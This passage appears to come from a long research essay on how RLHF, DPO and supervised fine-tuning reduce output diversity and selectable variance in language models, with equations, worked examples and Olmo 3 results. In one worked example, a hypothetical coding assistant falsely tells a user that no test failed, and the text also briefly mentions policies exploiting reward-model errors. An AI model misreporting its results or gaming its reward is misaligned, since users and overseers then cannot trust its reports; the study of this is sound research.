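The ordinary gradient also removes variation that the reward does not penalise. Under the replicator equation, two equally good answers keep the same ratio, but under the ordinary gradient the ratio shifts towards the more common one. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves the corresponding result for a weighted mixture of fixed policies. Suppose a model gives good answer A 40% of the time, equally good answer B 10% of the time and a bad answer otherwise. When the natural gradient has raised the total success rate to 99%, A and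 B have about 79% and 20%. With the ordinary gradient, they have about 96% and 3%. If a later reward scores B above A, the model trained with the ordinary gradient has lost most of the variance it needs, even though the earlier reward scored the two equally.

### Vanishing gradients

The two-answer example assumes a table of logits. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a related result for any model that produces text token by token through a softmax. For a single prompt, the size of the expected gradient satisfies

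$$\left\|\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r]\right\|\le 6LJ\,\sigma^{2/3}$$

Here $L$ is the length of the output, $J$ is a bound on how strongly the logits respond to the parameters, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward, the square root of selectable variance. The average reward does not appear in the bound, so a prompt gives almost no gradient whether its likely answers are all equally bad or all equally good. The same bound applies at the start of each iteration of PPO, an algorithm that many developers have used for RLHF.

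The study covered seven text-generation datasets to measure how often this happens, using two older models, GPT-2 and T5-base. Three of the datasets contained many prompts with almost no reward variance and a low average reward. Reinforcement learning changed the reward least on those prompts. On NarrativeQA, which asks questions about passages of text, the initial standard deviation of a prompt's reward had a correlation of 0.48 with how much reinforcement learning later changed that reward. For supervised fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05.

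A model may also fail on such prompts because it never samples a good answer. To separate this problem from small gradients, the researchers built classification tasks with so few possible labels that they could compute the gradient exactly. They pretrained each model on several randomly chosen labels per example, then rewarded a label that some examples had not been given in pretraining. Reinforcement learning still failed to reach a high reward on those examples in reasonable time, while supervised fine-tuning reached it quickly. In a simplified linear model, they proved that reinforcement learning takes time at least on the order of $1/\sigma^2$, and supervised fine-tuning at most on the order of $\ln(1/\sigma)$. Reducing the standard deviation tenfold makes the lower bound for reinforcement learning 100 times larger but adds only a constant to the upper bound for supervised fine-tuning.

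Higher learning rates, higher temperatures and an entropy bonus did not help on NarrativeQA, but some supervised fine-tuning beforehand raised the final training reward from 0.10 to 0.54. Fine-tuning with 40% of the usual steps and 1% of the labelled examples achieved 96% of the reward from full fine-tuning.

This evidence supports the mechanism but complicates the idea that training only depletes variance. The prompts lacked selectable variance because the pretrained model had not learned the task and often continued the passage instead of answering the question. Its continuations could differ in many ways and still earn the same low reward. Supervised fine-tuning often makes outputs less diverse, but here it left fewer prompts without selectable variance.

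### A lower bound on training time

A small gradient at the start would matter little if it grew quickly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, rule this out by showing that when reward variance is low, the higher derivatives of the RLHF objective are small too. If $\bar V$ is the initial selectable variance averaged over the training prompts, then the time $t$ needed to raise the average reward on any prompt by an amount $g$ satisfies

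$$t\ \ge\ \frac{\min\left\{1-e^{-g/9},\;1-e^{-7/(3\beta)}\right\}}{8L^2J^2}\cdot\frac{1}{\bar V^{1/3}}$$

where $L$ is now the maximum output length, $J$ bounds the response of the logits throughout the period, and $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. (With no penalty, only the term in $g$ counts.) The variance is that of the reward used in training, but the gain can be in any reward, including the one the developers really care about. A thousandfold reduction in variance makes the minimum time ten times longer.

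The proof assumes rewards between −1 and 1, infinitely small training steps and exact gradients rather than estimates from samples. The bound would weaken if the logits became much more responsive during training, because $J$ would rise. It is also far too loose to forecast the length of a training run, since $8L^2$ is already 8 million for outputs of 1,000 tokens. Low variance guarantees slow progress, but progress can also be slow when variance is high.

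Two further results, proved for tables of logits, concern the choice of reward model. First, a policy can learn arbitrarily slowly from a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly, if all the answers the policy is likely to produce get nearly equal scores, and it can learn quickly from one that ranks almost every pair wrongly but gives one good answer a much higher score than the rest. Second, the best reward model depends on the starting policy. Even when two policies have the same average true reward, one can learn quickly from a reward model and the other arbitrarily slowly, because the second almost never produces the answer that the model rewards. This is close to the claim about preference training, that an earlier stage leaves a policy with good scores but little chance of giving the answers that a later reward would favour.

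The main experiment used Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, after supervised fine-tuning. The researchers treated an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward, and trained five imperfect reward models to imitate it on different mixtures of data. They also made a version of ArmoRM with the same rankings but smaller gaps between scores. With all rewards normalised to a common scale, the reward variance was 0.11 for the altered version, 0.26 for ArmoRM, and between 0.31 and 0.63 for the imperfect models.

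After one pass through the training prompts, the initial variance correlated at 0.98 with the gain in the reward used for training and at 0.83 with the gain in the true reward. Accuracy alone correlated negatively with both gains, partly because the set included the perfectly accurate model with low variance. The average of accuracy and variance predicted the true gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. For the first couple of passes, training on some imperfect reward models improved the true reward more than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, this advantage faded, and the true reward could fall as the policy exploited the reward models' errors.

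In a second experiment, the researchers trained several Pythia and Llama models against four public reward models. The reward model that produced the most variance for every policy also produced the largest gains in its own score, but it did not produce the largest gains in true reward because it was inaccurate.

These correlations come from only a few reward models. The main experiment also kept the policy fixed and changed the reward, whereas the argument about preference training needs a fixed later reward and policies with different histories. The theorem covers both cases because it depends only on the variance. The experiments did not test whether preference training reduces that variance enough to matter.

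One possible fix is to multiply all rewards by a constant $c$, which multiplies the variance by $c^2$. This did not change the trends in the paper's preliminary tests. It also amplifies the sampling noise in the gradient, which is large relative to the signal when the variance is low.

### Groups with equal rewards

In practice, training algorithms use a few samples at a time. When all the answers in a group get the same reward, GRPO gives each an advantage of zero, so the prompt affects the update only through the KL penalty, if there is one. One answer in an all-wrong group might be nearly right, but the algorithm can't distinguish it from the others because they all get a reward of 0.

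With rewards of 0 and 1, a group of $n$ independent samples is all right with probability $p^n$ and all wrong with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of a mixed group is therefore

$$1-p^n-(1-p)^n$$

For a group of two this is $2p(1-p)$, exactly twice the selectable variance.

| Success probability | $n=8$ | $n=16$ | $n=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | >99% | >99% |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 57% | 81% | >99% |
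| 0.01 or 0.99 | 8% | 15% | 47% |
| 0.001 or 0.999 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6% |

When successes are very rare, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures grows roughly in proportion to its size, so a developer can offset some lost variance by drawing more samples per group. At $p=0.001$, though, only about one in 16 groups of 64 samples is mixed.

Rewards from a reward model are rarely exactly equal, so nearly every group gives some signal, though it can be misleading. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which rescales the update but adds no information to the scores. A group whose scores differ only in the third decimal place therefore produces advantages as large as a group with real differences in quality. If those small differences come from errors in the reward model, the update trains the policy on those errors.

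### Equal entropy, different selectable variance

Suppose a user asks a coding assistant whether its program passed all the tests, and one test failed. Two models each have eight equally likely answers. The first always admits the failure but phrases it in eight very different ways. The second admits the failure in four answers and denies it in the other four, but the answers differ by only a word or two, as in "one test failed" and "no test failed". Later training will give a reward of 1 for an honest answer and 0 for a dishonest one.

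| | Model that varies in wording | Model that varies in honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy over answers | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Variety of wording | High | Low |
| Pass@1 | 100% | 50% |
| Pass@4 | 100% | 94% |
| Selectable variance for honesty | 0 | 0.25 |

Entropy does not separate the two models, because it depends only on the answers' probabilities, not on their content. Measures of wording would rank the models in the wrong order. Pass@k gives the first model the higher score, which correctly reflects that it needs no further training in honesty on this prompt. If all eight of its answers had denied the failure, pass@k would be 0% for every $k$ and the selectable variance would still be zero, but the model would have a serious problem that reinforcement learning on this prompt could hardly correct.

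With $n$ samples and a success rate of $p$, the chance of at least one success (pass@n) is $1-(1-p)^n$. The chance of a mixed group is pass@n minus $p^n$, the chance that every sample succeeds. The two are nearly equal when successes are rare, so pass@k is a useful guide on hard problems. The gap grows as $p$ approaches 1. With a 99% success rate and eight samples, pass@8 is practically 100%, but only 8% of groups are mixed.

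If later training instead rewarded short answers, the model with varied wording could have plenty of selectable variance and the other model almost none. Selectable variance therefore depends on both the policy and the reward, just as a fly population's usable variance depends on which scents the females prefer. For a developer who does not yet know the later reward, high entropy is at best a sign that the policy might have selectable variance under several different rewards.

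### Where the mapping fails

The comparison treats a model's possible answers as a population, but a model is one set of weights, and its answers do not reproduce. *Theory of collective learning in populations of adaptive agents* (Jung, Asnacios and colleagues, 2026) models a system much closer to biology, in which many small robots each have their own policy. When two meet, the one with the lower reward usually copies the other's policy, and occasional random changes keep the policies from all becoming the same. Copying can remove variance in that system because variance there means differences between individuals, which a single language model does not contain.

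In *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, Frank (2025) argues that the same mathematics covers both cases. Each update is a force that improves performance, multiplied by a matrix that sets how far the parameters can move in each direction, plus terms for bias and noise. In a population, the matrix contains the variances and covariances of the traits. For a single set of parameters, it reflects other aspects of geometry, and in ordinary gradient descent it is constant, so training cannot deplete it. The depletion in a language model therefore occurs in the probabilities of its answers, not in its weights. Frank also describes the law as a notational partition of change, not an empirical hypothesis, so the shared form is not evidence that breeding and preference training behave alike.

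A softmax policy also cannot reach fixation. Every finite logit gives a probability above zero, and multiplying by $e^{-\eta r}$ exactly reverses a reweighting by $e^{\eta r}$. In principle, selection alone can therefore undo earlier selection, which is impossible once a gene variant has disappeared. In practice, the difference between a very low probability and zero may be small. Eight samples for each of the 105,000 prompts in Olmo 3's last stage would make 840,000 answers, and a kind of answer with a probability of one in 100 million on every prompt would most likely never appear among them.

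Shared weights make a larger difference. In a table of logits, rewarding one answer affects the others only because the probabilities must sum to 1. In a neural network, a small step of size $\alpha$ changes the log-probability of any answer $y'$ by approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi(y')\approx\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\left(r(y)-\bar r\right)K(y,y')\right]$$

where $K(y,y')=\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y)\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y')$ measures how far the two answers depend on the same weights in the same way. Rewarding one honest answer can therefore make other honest answers more likely, including ones the model has never produced. The effect also crosses from one prompt to another, so a prompt with no selectable variance can still improve if training on other prompts moves the right weights. This is why the 2025 bound on training time uses the variance averaged over all training prompts.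 If rewards do not vary on any of them, the expression is zero for every answer: shared weights can spread a signal but cannot create one.

Barzdukas and colleagues showed that selection on one set of prompts can remove behaviour that another set would have rewarded. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, to answer under one of two names. As "Alice" it answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, and as "Bob" it did the opposite. The questions were the same apart from the label. At first the model used each name about half the time. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on A questions only, rewarding correct answers and ignoring the name. The model became Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions. The researchers built the two personas deliberately, and ordinary models may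 not divide so neatly.

This spread resembles inheritance, because answers that rely on the same features change together. It also resembles mutation, because answers that were almost impossible can become likely without being scored. The Price equation, applied to answers, cannot separate these effects from selection, because it counts every change in an answer's probability as fitness, whether the reward acted on that answer or on a related one.

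The resemblance to mutation is limited, because mutations arise at random with respect to what selection favours. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) removes that randomness by modelling AI programs that design their own successors, while people decide which ones receive computing power. Fisher's theorem guarantees rising fitness only when mutation is absent, and with directed changes average fitness can rise or fall regardless of the variance. Harris's population consists of whole programs, but gradient updates are also directed. They could supply useful new answers much faster than mutation supplies useful genes, or they could suppress answers that were never scored. The outcome depends on $K$, which depends on how the particular network represents its answers.

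## How preference training uses up variance

It is hard to predict how shared weights will change answers that a model never samples, but the RLHF objective has a known optimum, the exponential reweighting with $\eta=1/\beta$:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

How much variance this removes depends on the scale of the reward, which comes from the way developers fit reward models.

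### Amplified majorities

Most reward models follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference in reward between two answers is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one to the other. If raters prefer $y$ to $y'$ with probability $p$, the optimum gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(y')}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives this result and reports that developers typically set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. Training therefore raises the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100. A 60/40 preference has odds of 1.5, so with $\beta=0.1$ training multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by $1.5^{10}$, about 58. The table shows how often the optimal policy gives the favoured answer if the starting policy gave both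 answers equally often.

| Raters' preference | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60/40 | 60% | 98% | >99.99% |
| 80/20 | 80% | 99.9999% | >99.9999% |

Amplification is sometimes useful. A 60/40 split can mean that 60% of raters firmly prefer one answer, or that every rater is unsure and picks it 60% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model assigns the same difference in reward to both cases. If the split is noise around a real difference in quality, amplification works like a majority vote and corrects individual errors. Slocum and colleagues make this point about one of their datasets, where raters disagreed 37% of the time. If the split reflects a real difference in taste, the model almost stops producing the answers the minority prefers.

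Slocum and colleagues also suggest that training would settle on one of two synonyms that a rater likes about equally. Their formula does not support this for an exact tie, because odds of 1 raised to any power are still 1. Any loss of diversity among equally liked answers must therefore have another cause. Even a 51/49 preference multiplies the odds by only 1.5 at $\beta=0.1$.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term preference collapse for the extreme case in which a policy virtually disregards a minority preference. Without a penalty, this always happens at the optimum. If 51% of raters prefer one answer, the policy with the highest reward gives that answer every time. The KL penalty prevents complete collapse for any fixed pair of answers, but it pulls the policy towards a starting model whose proportions need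 not match anyone's preferences. The resulting bias persists even if the reward model represents the raters perfectly, and in some cases the policy's split between two answers approaches 0% to 100%. Xiao and colleagues show that other penalties from the same mathematical family do not remove the bias. Stopping training early does not eliminate it either, because the training target is itself biased.

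These results describe the optimum, and real training runs often stop short of it. Developers may also rescale the rewards, which changes the effect of a given $\beta$. The calculation therefore gives the direction and rough strength of training's effect, but a finished model may have lost more or less variance than predicted.

### The role of the KL penalty

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that narrow outputs are often the correct solution to the problem developers set. They show that maximising the RLHF objective is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from the policy to $\pi^*$. If $\pi^*$ is narrow, better optimisation and more computing power only bring the model closer to it. With $\beta=0.001$, if two answers are equally likely before training and their rewards differ by 0.1, $\pi^*$ favours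 the higher-reward answer by odds of more than $10^{43}$ to 1.

Two answers with the same reward keep their starting ratio whatever the value of $\beta$, as they do under the replicator equation. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure too, since they call a target diverse only if every high-reward answer has a high probability. In the comparison with breeding, however, training that leaves the ratio unchanged has failed to add variance but has not removed any.

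A low $\beta$ can help a rare answer if its reward is higher. In one of the paper's examples, a common answer has a reward of 0.75 and a rarer one has a reward of 1. The two become equally likely at $\beta\approx0.13$, and below that value the rarer answer is more likely. Selection first increases the variance and then uses it up, as it does with a rare but favourable gene variant.

Researchers disagree about whether the penalty causes the narrowing. Slocum and colleagues say it does, whereas *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the narrowing to maximising average reward and treats the penalty as counteracting it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) offers a proof that the penalty prevents collapse, because the optimal policy gives a nonzero probability to every answer the starting policy could produce.

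These positions are closer than they sound. Removing the penalty would leave only the answers with the highest reward, so the penalty does preserve diversity compared with having none. But at $\beta=0.1$ an 80/20 preference leaves the less popular answer with a probability of only about one in a million. The more useful part of the disagreement concerns the two components of the penalty:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=H(\pi)+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\right]$$

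The entropy term $H(\pi)$ favours a spread of answers, and the second term favours answers the starting policy already produced often. $\beta$ sets the weight of both.

### Raters' bias towards typical text

Raters may themselves prefer what the base model already tends to write. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper that also proposes a way to recover diversity through prompting, call this typicality bias. They draw on psychological research showing that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. Apart from a noise term that is the same for every answer to a prompt, they model the reward as

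$$r(x,y)=r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. The optimum then becomes

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}\,e^{r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)/\beta},\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Answers with the same true reward no longer keep their starting proportions. Any positive $\alpha$ makes $\gamma$ greater than 1, which shifts probability from the less common of these answers to the more common ones. This resembles lowering the sampling temperature over whole answers.

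To test for the bias, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated correctness and overall helpfulness separately. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. The answer with the higher probability under a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another. However, $\alpha$ may partly measure a legitimate preference, because the clearer of two equally correct answers may be both more helpful and more predictable.

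The size of the effect on training is much less certain than its direction. With $\alpha=0.57$ and $\beta=0.1$, $\gamma$ is 6.7, which would turn a 2:1 ratio between equally good answers into about 104:1. However, Zhang and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ from log-likelihood per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If both answers have 100 tokens, converting $\alpha$ to the whole-answer scale divides it by 100. That reduces $\gamma$ to about 1.06 and the final ratio to about 2.1:1.

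AI judges may have a similar bias. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites work by Wataoka and colleagues in which models that seemed to prefer their own writing actually preferred predictable text. It also reports that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely increases its preference for predictable text when it acts as a judge. This is some evidence against a feedback loop in which models with less diverse output become judges with narrower preferences.

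### Chance loss among equally good answers

Training can also remove variation between answers that receive the same reward. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* for a bandit, a simple problem where a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward. In their setup, several good options give a reward of 1 and one bad option gives 0. The policy is a softmax over a table of logits.

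Without a KL penalty, and with small enough training steps, the policy converges with probability 1 on a single good option. The theorem covers GRPO and REINFORCE, an older algorithm that reinforces each sampled option in proportion to its reward. Once REINFORCE has nearly eliminated the bad option, the average change in each good option's logit is close to zero. Each sample still raises the sampled option's logit and lowers the others, and these random steps accumulate until one option has almost all the probability.

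Genetic drift has the same effect on gene variants that make no difference to fitness. In a finite population, their frequencies rise and fall by chance until only one variant remains. The analogy is imperfect because, while bad answers remain, the ordinary gradient also favours whichever good answer is more common. Under GRPO, the drift also slows as bad answers become rare, because in more groups all the answers get the same reward. The theorem describes endless training and does not give the speed of the collapse.

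In a second theorem, Dang and colleagues show that if REINFORCE with the KL penalty converges, the good options keep their starting proportions. The penalty can therefore protect diversity but cannot restore what an earlier stage of training removed. The theorem does not cover GRPO.

The protection can be very weak in practice. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for each. They repeated this with different random seeds and with values of $\beta$ from 0.001 to 0.03. The exact optimum of the ordinary objective keeps both answers, yet all but one of the runs with that objective settled on a single answer, usually "1", which the starting model favoured.

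If a model moves from an even split between two equally good answers to giving only one of them, its reward stays the same and its KL divergence rises by $\log2\approx0.69$. At $\beta=0.001$, this lowers the objective by only 0.0007, which suggests that the penalty hardly opposes random drift.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another difficulty, which arises with longer outputs. A model can easily concentrate on one valid text by favouring a particular token at each step. To remove all invalid texts and keep the valid ones in their original proportions, it would have to coordinate its probabilities at every point where the texts diverge. The paper therefore predicts that, with a small $\beta$, training will drift towards a few outputs even when the exact optimum is broad. GX-Chen and colleagues instead assume that large networks are flexible enough to match the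 target, which is safe for a choice between two digits but less so for an essay.

### A worked example

Suppose a base model gives four kinds of answer to a question, because each answer can be good or poor and can sound confident or express uncertainty.

| | Base model | Poor answers removed | 60/40 taste for confidence added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, confident | 40% | 80% | 99.57% |
| Good, flags uncertainty | 10% | 20% | 0.43% |
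| Poor, confident | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Poor, flags uncertainty | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| **Variance in flagging** | 0.2275 | 0.16 | 0.0043 |
| **Mixed groups of eight** | 97% | 83% | 3% |

The base model flags uncertainty in a fifth of its good answers and half of its poor ones. Overall, it flags uncertainty in 35% of its answers, so the variance in flagging is $0.35\times0.65=0.2275$. If raters choose a good answer over a poor one 80% of the time, training with $\beta=0.1$ multiplies the odds of a good answer by $4^{10}$, about a million. Poor answers practically disappear, while the share of good answers that flag uncertainty stays at a fifth. Flagging therefore falls to 20% and its variance to $0.2\times0.8=0.16$, although nobody has judged flagging itself.

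Suppose raters also prefer the confident version 60/40 when two answers are equally good. The odds of a confident answer rise from 4 to $4\times1.5^{10}$, or about 231. Only 0.43% of answers now flag uncertainty, and the variance in flagging has fallen from 0.16 to about 0.0043, a factor of roughly 37.

The developers may later decide that the model sounds too confident and reward it for flagging uncertainty. With the base model, about 97% of groups of eight answers would have included both answers that flag uncertainty and answers that don't, and so provided a training signal. After preference training, only about 3% do. If the policy were a simple table of logits trained with the ordinary gradient, it would take about 94 times as long to reach 50% flagging as from the base model.

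The variance in quality also fell, from 0.25 to almost nothing, which was the purpose of the training. The loss of variance in flagging was an unwanted side effect, and most of it came from a preference too mild for any developer to think it justified removing the alternative.

The size of the loss depends heavily on the assumptions. With $\beta=0.2$ for the confidence preference, 3.2% of answers would still flag uncertainty, while $\beta=0.05$ would leave 0.0075%. If raters had preferred flagging by the same margin, 93.5% of answers would flag uncertainty and the variance would be 0.061. Removing poor answers can also increase variance. If 25% of all answers had been good and confident, 25% good and flagging, 40% poor and confident, and 10% poor and flagging, removing the poor ones would have raised the share that flag uncertainty from 35% to 50% and the variance from 0.2275 to 0.25.

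### Changing the training objective

The simplest change is a larger $\beta$, but this also limits what the model can learn. *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that in GRPO training on mathematics, $\beta=0.04$ delayed collapse but gave much lower accuracy than the paper's own method of varying the prompts. *SAGE* (2026), reviewing earlier work on checkable rewards, notes that a weaker penalty can raise pass@k but often makes training unstable and leads to lower pass@1 or to models exploiting flaws in the reward.

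**Separating entropy from the reference.** Slocum and colleagues give the two parts of the KL penalty separate weights. If $\tau$ is the weight on entropy and $\beta$ the weight on the reference term, the optimum is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\beta/\tau}\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$$

Setting $\tau=\beta$ gives ordinary RLHF. A larger $\tau$ flattens the distribution over whole answers while keeping their ranking by probability. In the worked example, if each kind of answer is a single text, doubling $\tau$ to 0.2 raises flagging from 0.43% to about 6% and mixed groups from 3% to about 40%, while poor answers return at a rate of only 0.08%. A real model can produce far more different poor texts than good ones, so the same flattening would probably bring back more poor answers.

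Slocum and colleagues tested a DPO version of this method on Mistral-7B, an open model. On chat prompts, it gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity than DPO with a raised sampling temperature, in all nine pairings of three quality measures with three diversity measures. In mathematics, ordinary DPO was best on easy and medium problems. On the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, the new method scored 10% higher than DPO when each model had 128 attempts, and it needed only 84 attempts to match DPO's result. Raising the entropy weight eventually lowered quality, and the best settings were well below the value that would reproduce raters' proportions.

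Xiao and colleagues aim for those proportions directly. They replace the KL penalty with an entropy bonus of weight 1, so the optimal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $e^{r}$. Without the penalty, the text could drift away from ordinary language, so they restrict the method to responses that resemble it. The divergence between the policy and the reward model's preferences fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, two older open models. The method is designed to reduce this divergence, so the result does not show that the answers were better.

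Exact matching would also reproduce raters' mistakes. In the worked example, the model would flag uncertainty 40% of the time, but it would give a poor answer 20% of the time, because raters chose the poor answer in one comparison out of five.

**Rescaling rewards.** GX-Chen and colleagues instead raise the reward of good answers that the starting policy rarely gives. The developer sets a quality threshold, and the algorithm takes the most common answer above it, $z$, as an anchor. Every other answer above the threshold then receives the reward

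$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\left[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\right]$$

At the optimum, all answers above the threshold are equally likely. In the worked example, confident and flagging answers would each have a 50% probability, and the variance in flagging would be 0.25, higher than in the base model. The method removes the raters' mild preference along with its amplification, so developers must be willing to ignore differences in quality above the threshold.

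In the task with two digits, many runs with this method learned to produce 1 and 2 about equally often. The researchers also trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended requests with a reward model. One version of the method produced 4.62 distinct kinds of answer on average, compared with 4.01 for the starting model and 3.96 for GRPO. A separate reward model also scored its answers higher than GRPO's. But the diversity of meaning in its answers, measured with embeddings, was 0.193, the same as for GRPO and below the starting model's 0.220. The researchers did not then train these models for a different reward, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the extra variety would have been useful.

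*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* divides the reward for each outcome by that outcome's current probability, which makes the final probabilities proportional to reward. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) explains that the method estimates the current probabilities by counting how often each outcome occurs. This suits tasks with a limited set of outcomes. Long texts rarely repeat exactly, so developers would first have to decide which texts count as the same outcome.

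**Choosing or weighting pairs for diversity.** Developers can also change the preference data before training. In the worked example, if they chose pairs of good answers so that confident and flagging answers won equally often, the 60/40 preference would disappear from the data. Flagging would stay at 20% and its variance at 0.16. *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) keeps the pairs but adds to the DPO objective a measure of how unusual an answer is. It reports more varied stories without a loss of quality.

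A reward for diversity also needs a quality check, because a model can otherwise earn it by switching language, padding its answers or straying from the question. *Forty Shades of Blue* therefore counts diversity only when an output passes a quality threshold. Developers can balance preference pairs for flagging only if they know in advance that flagging will matter, but a general reward for unusual wording could produce many new phrasings of the same confident answer.

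## How much diversity is lost, and whether it is gone or unexpressed

Changing the preference objective would help most if preference training caused most of the loss. In Olmo 3, supervised fine-tuning often removed more.

Karouzos and colleagues compared thirteen Olmo 3 checkpoints, each with about 7 billion parameters. One is the base model. Three belong to Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and three to Instruct, which answers directly. The other six, called RL-Zero, were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. The researchers tested every checkpoint on fifteen tasks, including summaries, programming, mathematics, fiction and contested topics. They sampled sixteen answers to each prompt, using the same settings throughout, and removed the reasoning text so that only final answers counted.

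### Where Olmo 3 lost its diversity

The table shows average changes in embedding distance, in percentage points of the base model's value.

| | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

In Think, supervised fine-tuning removed more diversity than DPO on all fifteen tasks, but in Instruct, DPO removed more on six tasks. One of the six was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, where DPO removed 48 points and supervised fine-tuning removed 8. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, DPO raised Instruct's diversity by 21 points, and reinforcement learning then cut it by 37.

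Instruct's figure for supervised fine-tuning also combines a fall and a rise, because its developers started from Think's fine-tuned checkpoint rather than the base model. That checkpoint had dropped to 38% of the base model's diversity, and further fine-tuning on broader data raised it to 62%. DPO then reduced it to 39%, and reinforcement learning reduced it to 34%.

The first premise of the comparison with breeding is that preference training narrows what a model samples. These results weaken that premise but don't refute it. DPO removed a good deal of diversity from Instruct, but preference training was not the main cause of the loss in either variant. Even with a method that preserved diversity perfectly in place of DPO, the Think model would have kept well under half of its original range.

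The order of the stages makes DPO's own effect hard to judge. DPO removed about a tenth of the remaining diversity in Think and over a third in Instruct. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that when a model's answers are already alike, the preferred and rejected answers differ little, so DPO makes only small changes. The two variants were also trained on different preference pairs. No checkpoint went straight from the base model to DPO, so the study does not show how much diversity DPO would remove from a model that had not already lost some in an earlier stage.

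Part of the diversity lost in supervised fine-tuning may come from earlier preference or reward training, because Think learned to imitate answers from two models that had already been through post-training. A model that imitates two teachers copies their range of answers, which excludes whatever their own training removed. This is closer to a population bottleneck in breeding than to selection. A breeder who restarts a flock from two families loses most of the variants those families lack, whether or not they were useful.

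RL-Zero kept nearly all of its diversity, but it also improved less. Its versions answered 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems correctly on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. An AI judge preferred RL-Zero's stories to the base model's only about half the time. Some of the preserved diversity therefore reflects how little the training changed the model. These results don't show that developers could reach Think's accuracy with RL-Zero training and still keep 93% of the diversity.

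Results from other models support a role for both supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked models to answer at random in stated proportions, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%. They measured the total variation distance between the answers and the target, which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap. In OLMo 2, an earlier generation of the same family, the average distance was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO each increased the distance by about 0.09.

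Diversity can fall without preference training. Mistral-7B-v0.3, which its developers describe as having had supervised fine-tuning but no RLHF, went from 0.20 to 0.45 (lower is better). But further training doesn't always reduce diversity. A version of Qwen2.5 with trillions of extra tokens of ordinary pretraining, mostly aimed at code, scored 0.168, slightly better than its base model's 0.203, while the instruction-tuned version scored 0.540.

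### The earlier comparison of RLHF with supervised fine-tuning

In the best-known earlier result, preference training seems to account for more of the loss. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained LLaMA 7B, an early open model, to summarise Reddit posts, and also tested existing instruction-following models. They drew sixteen outputs for each of 500 prompts and measured differences in wording, meaning and logical content.

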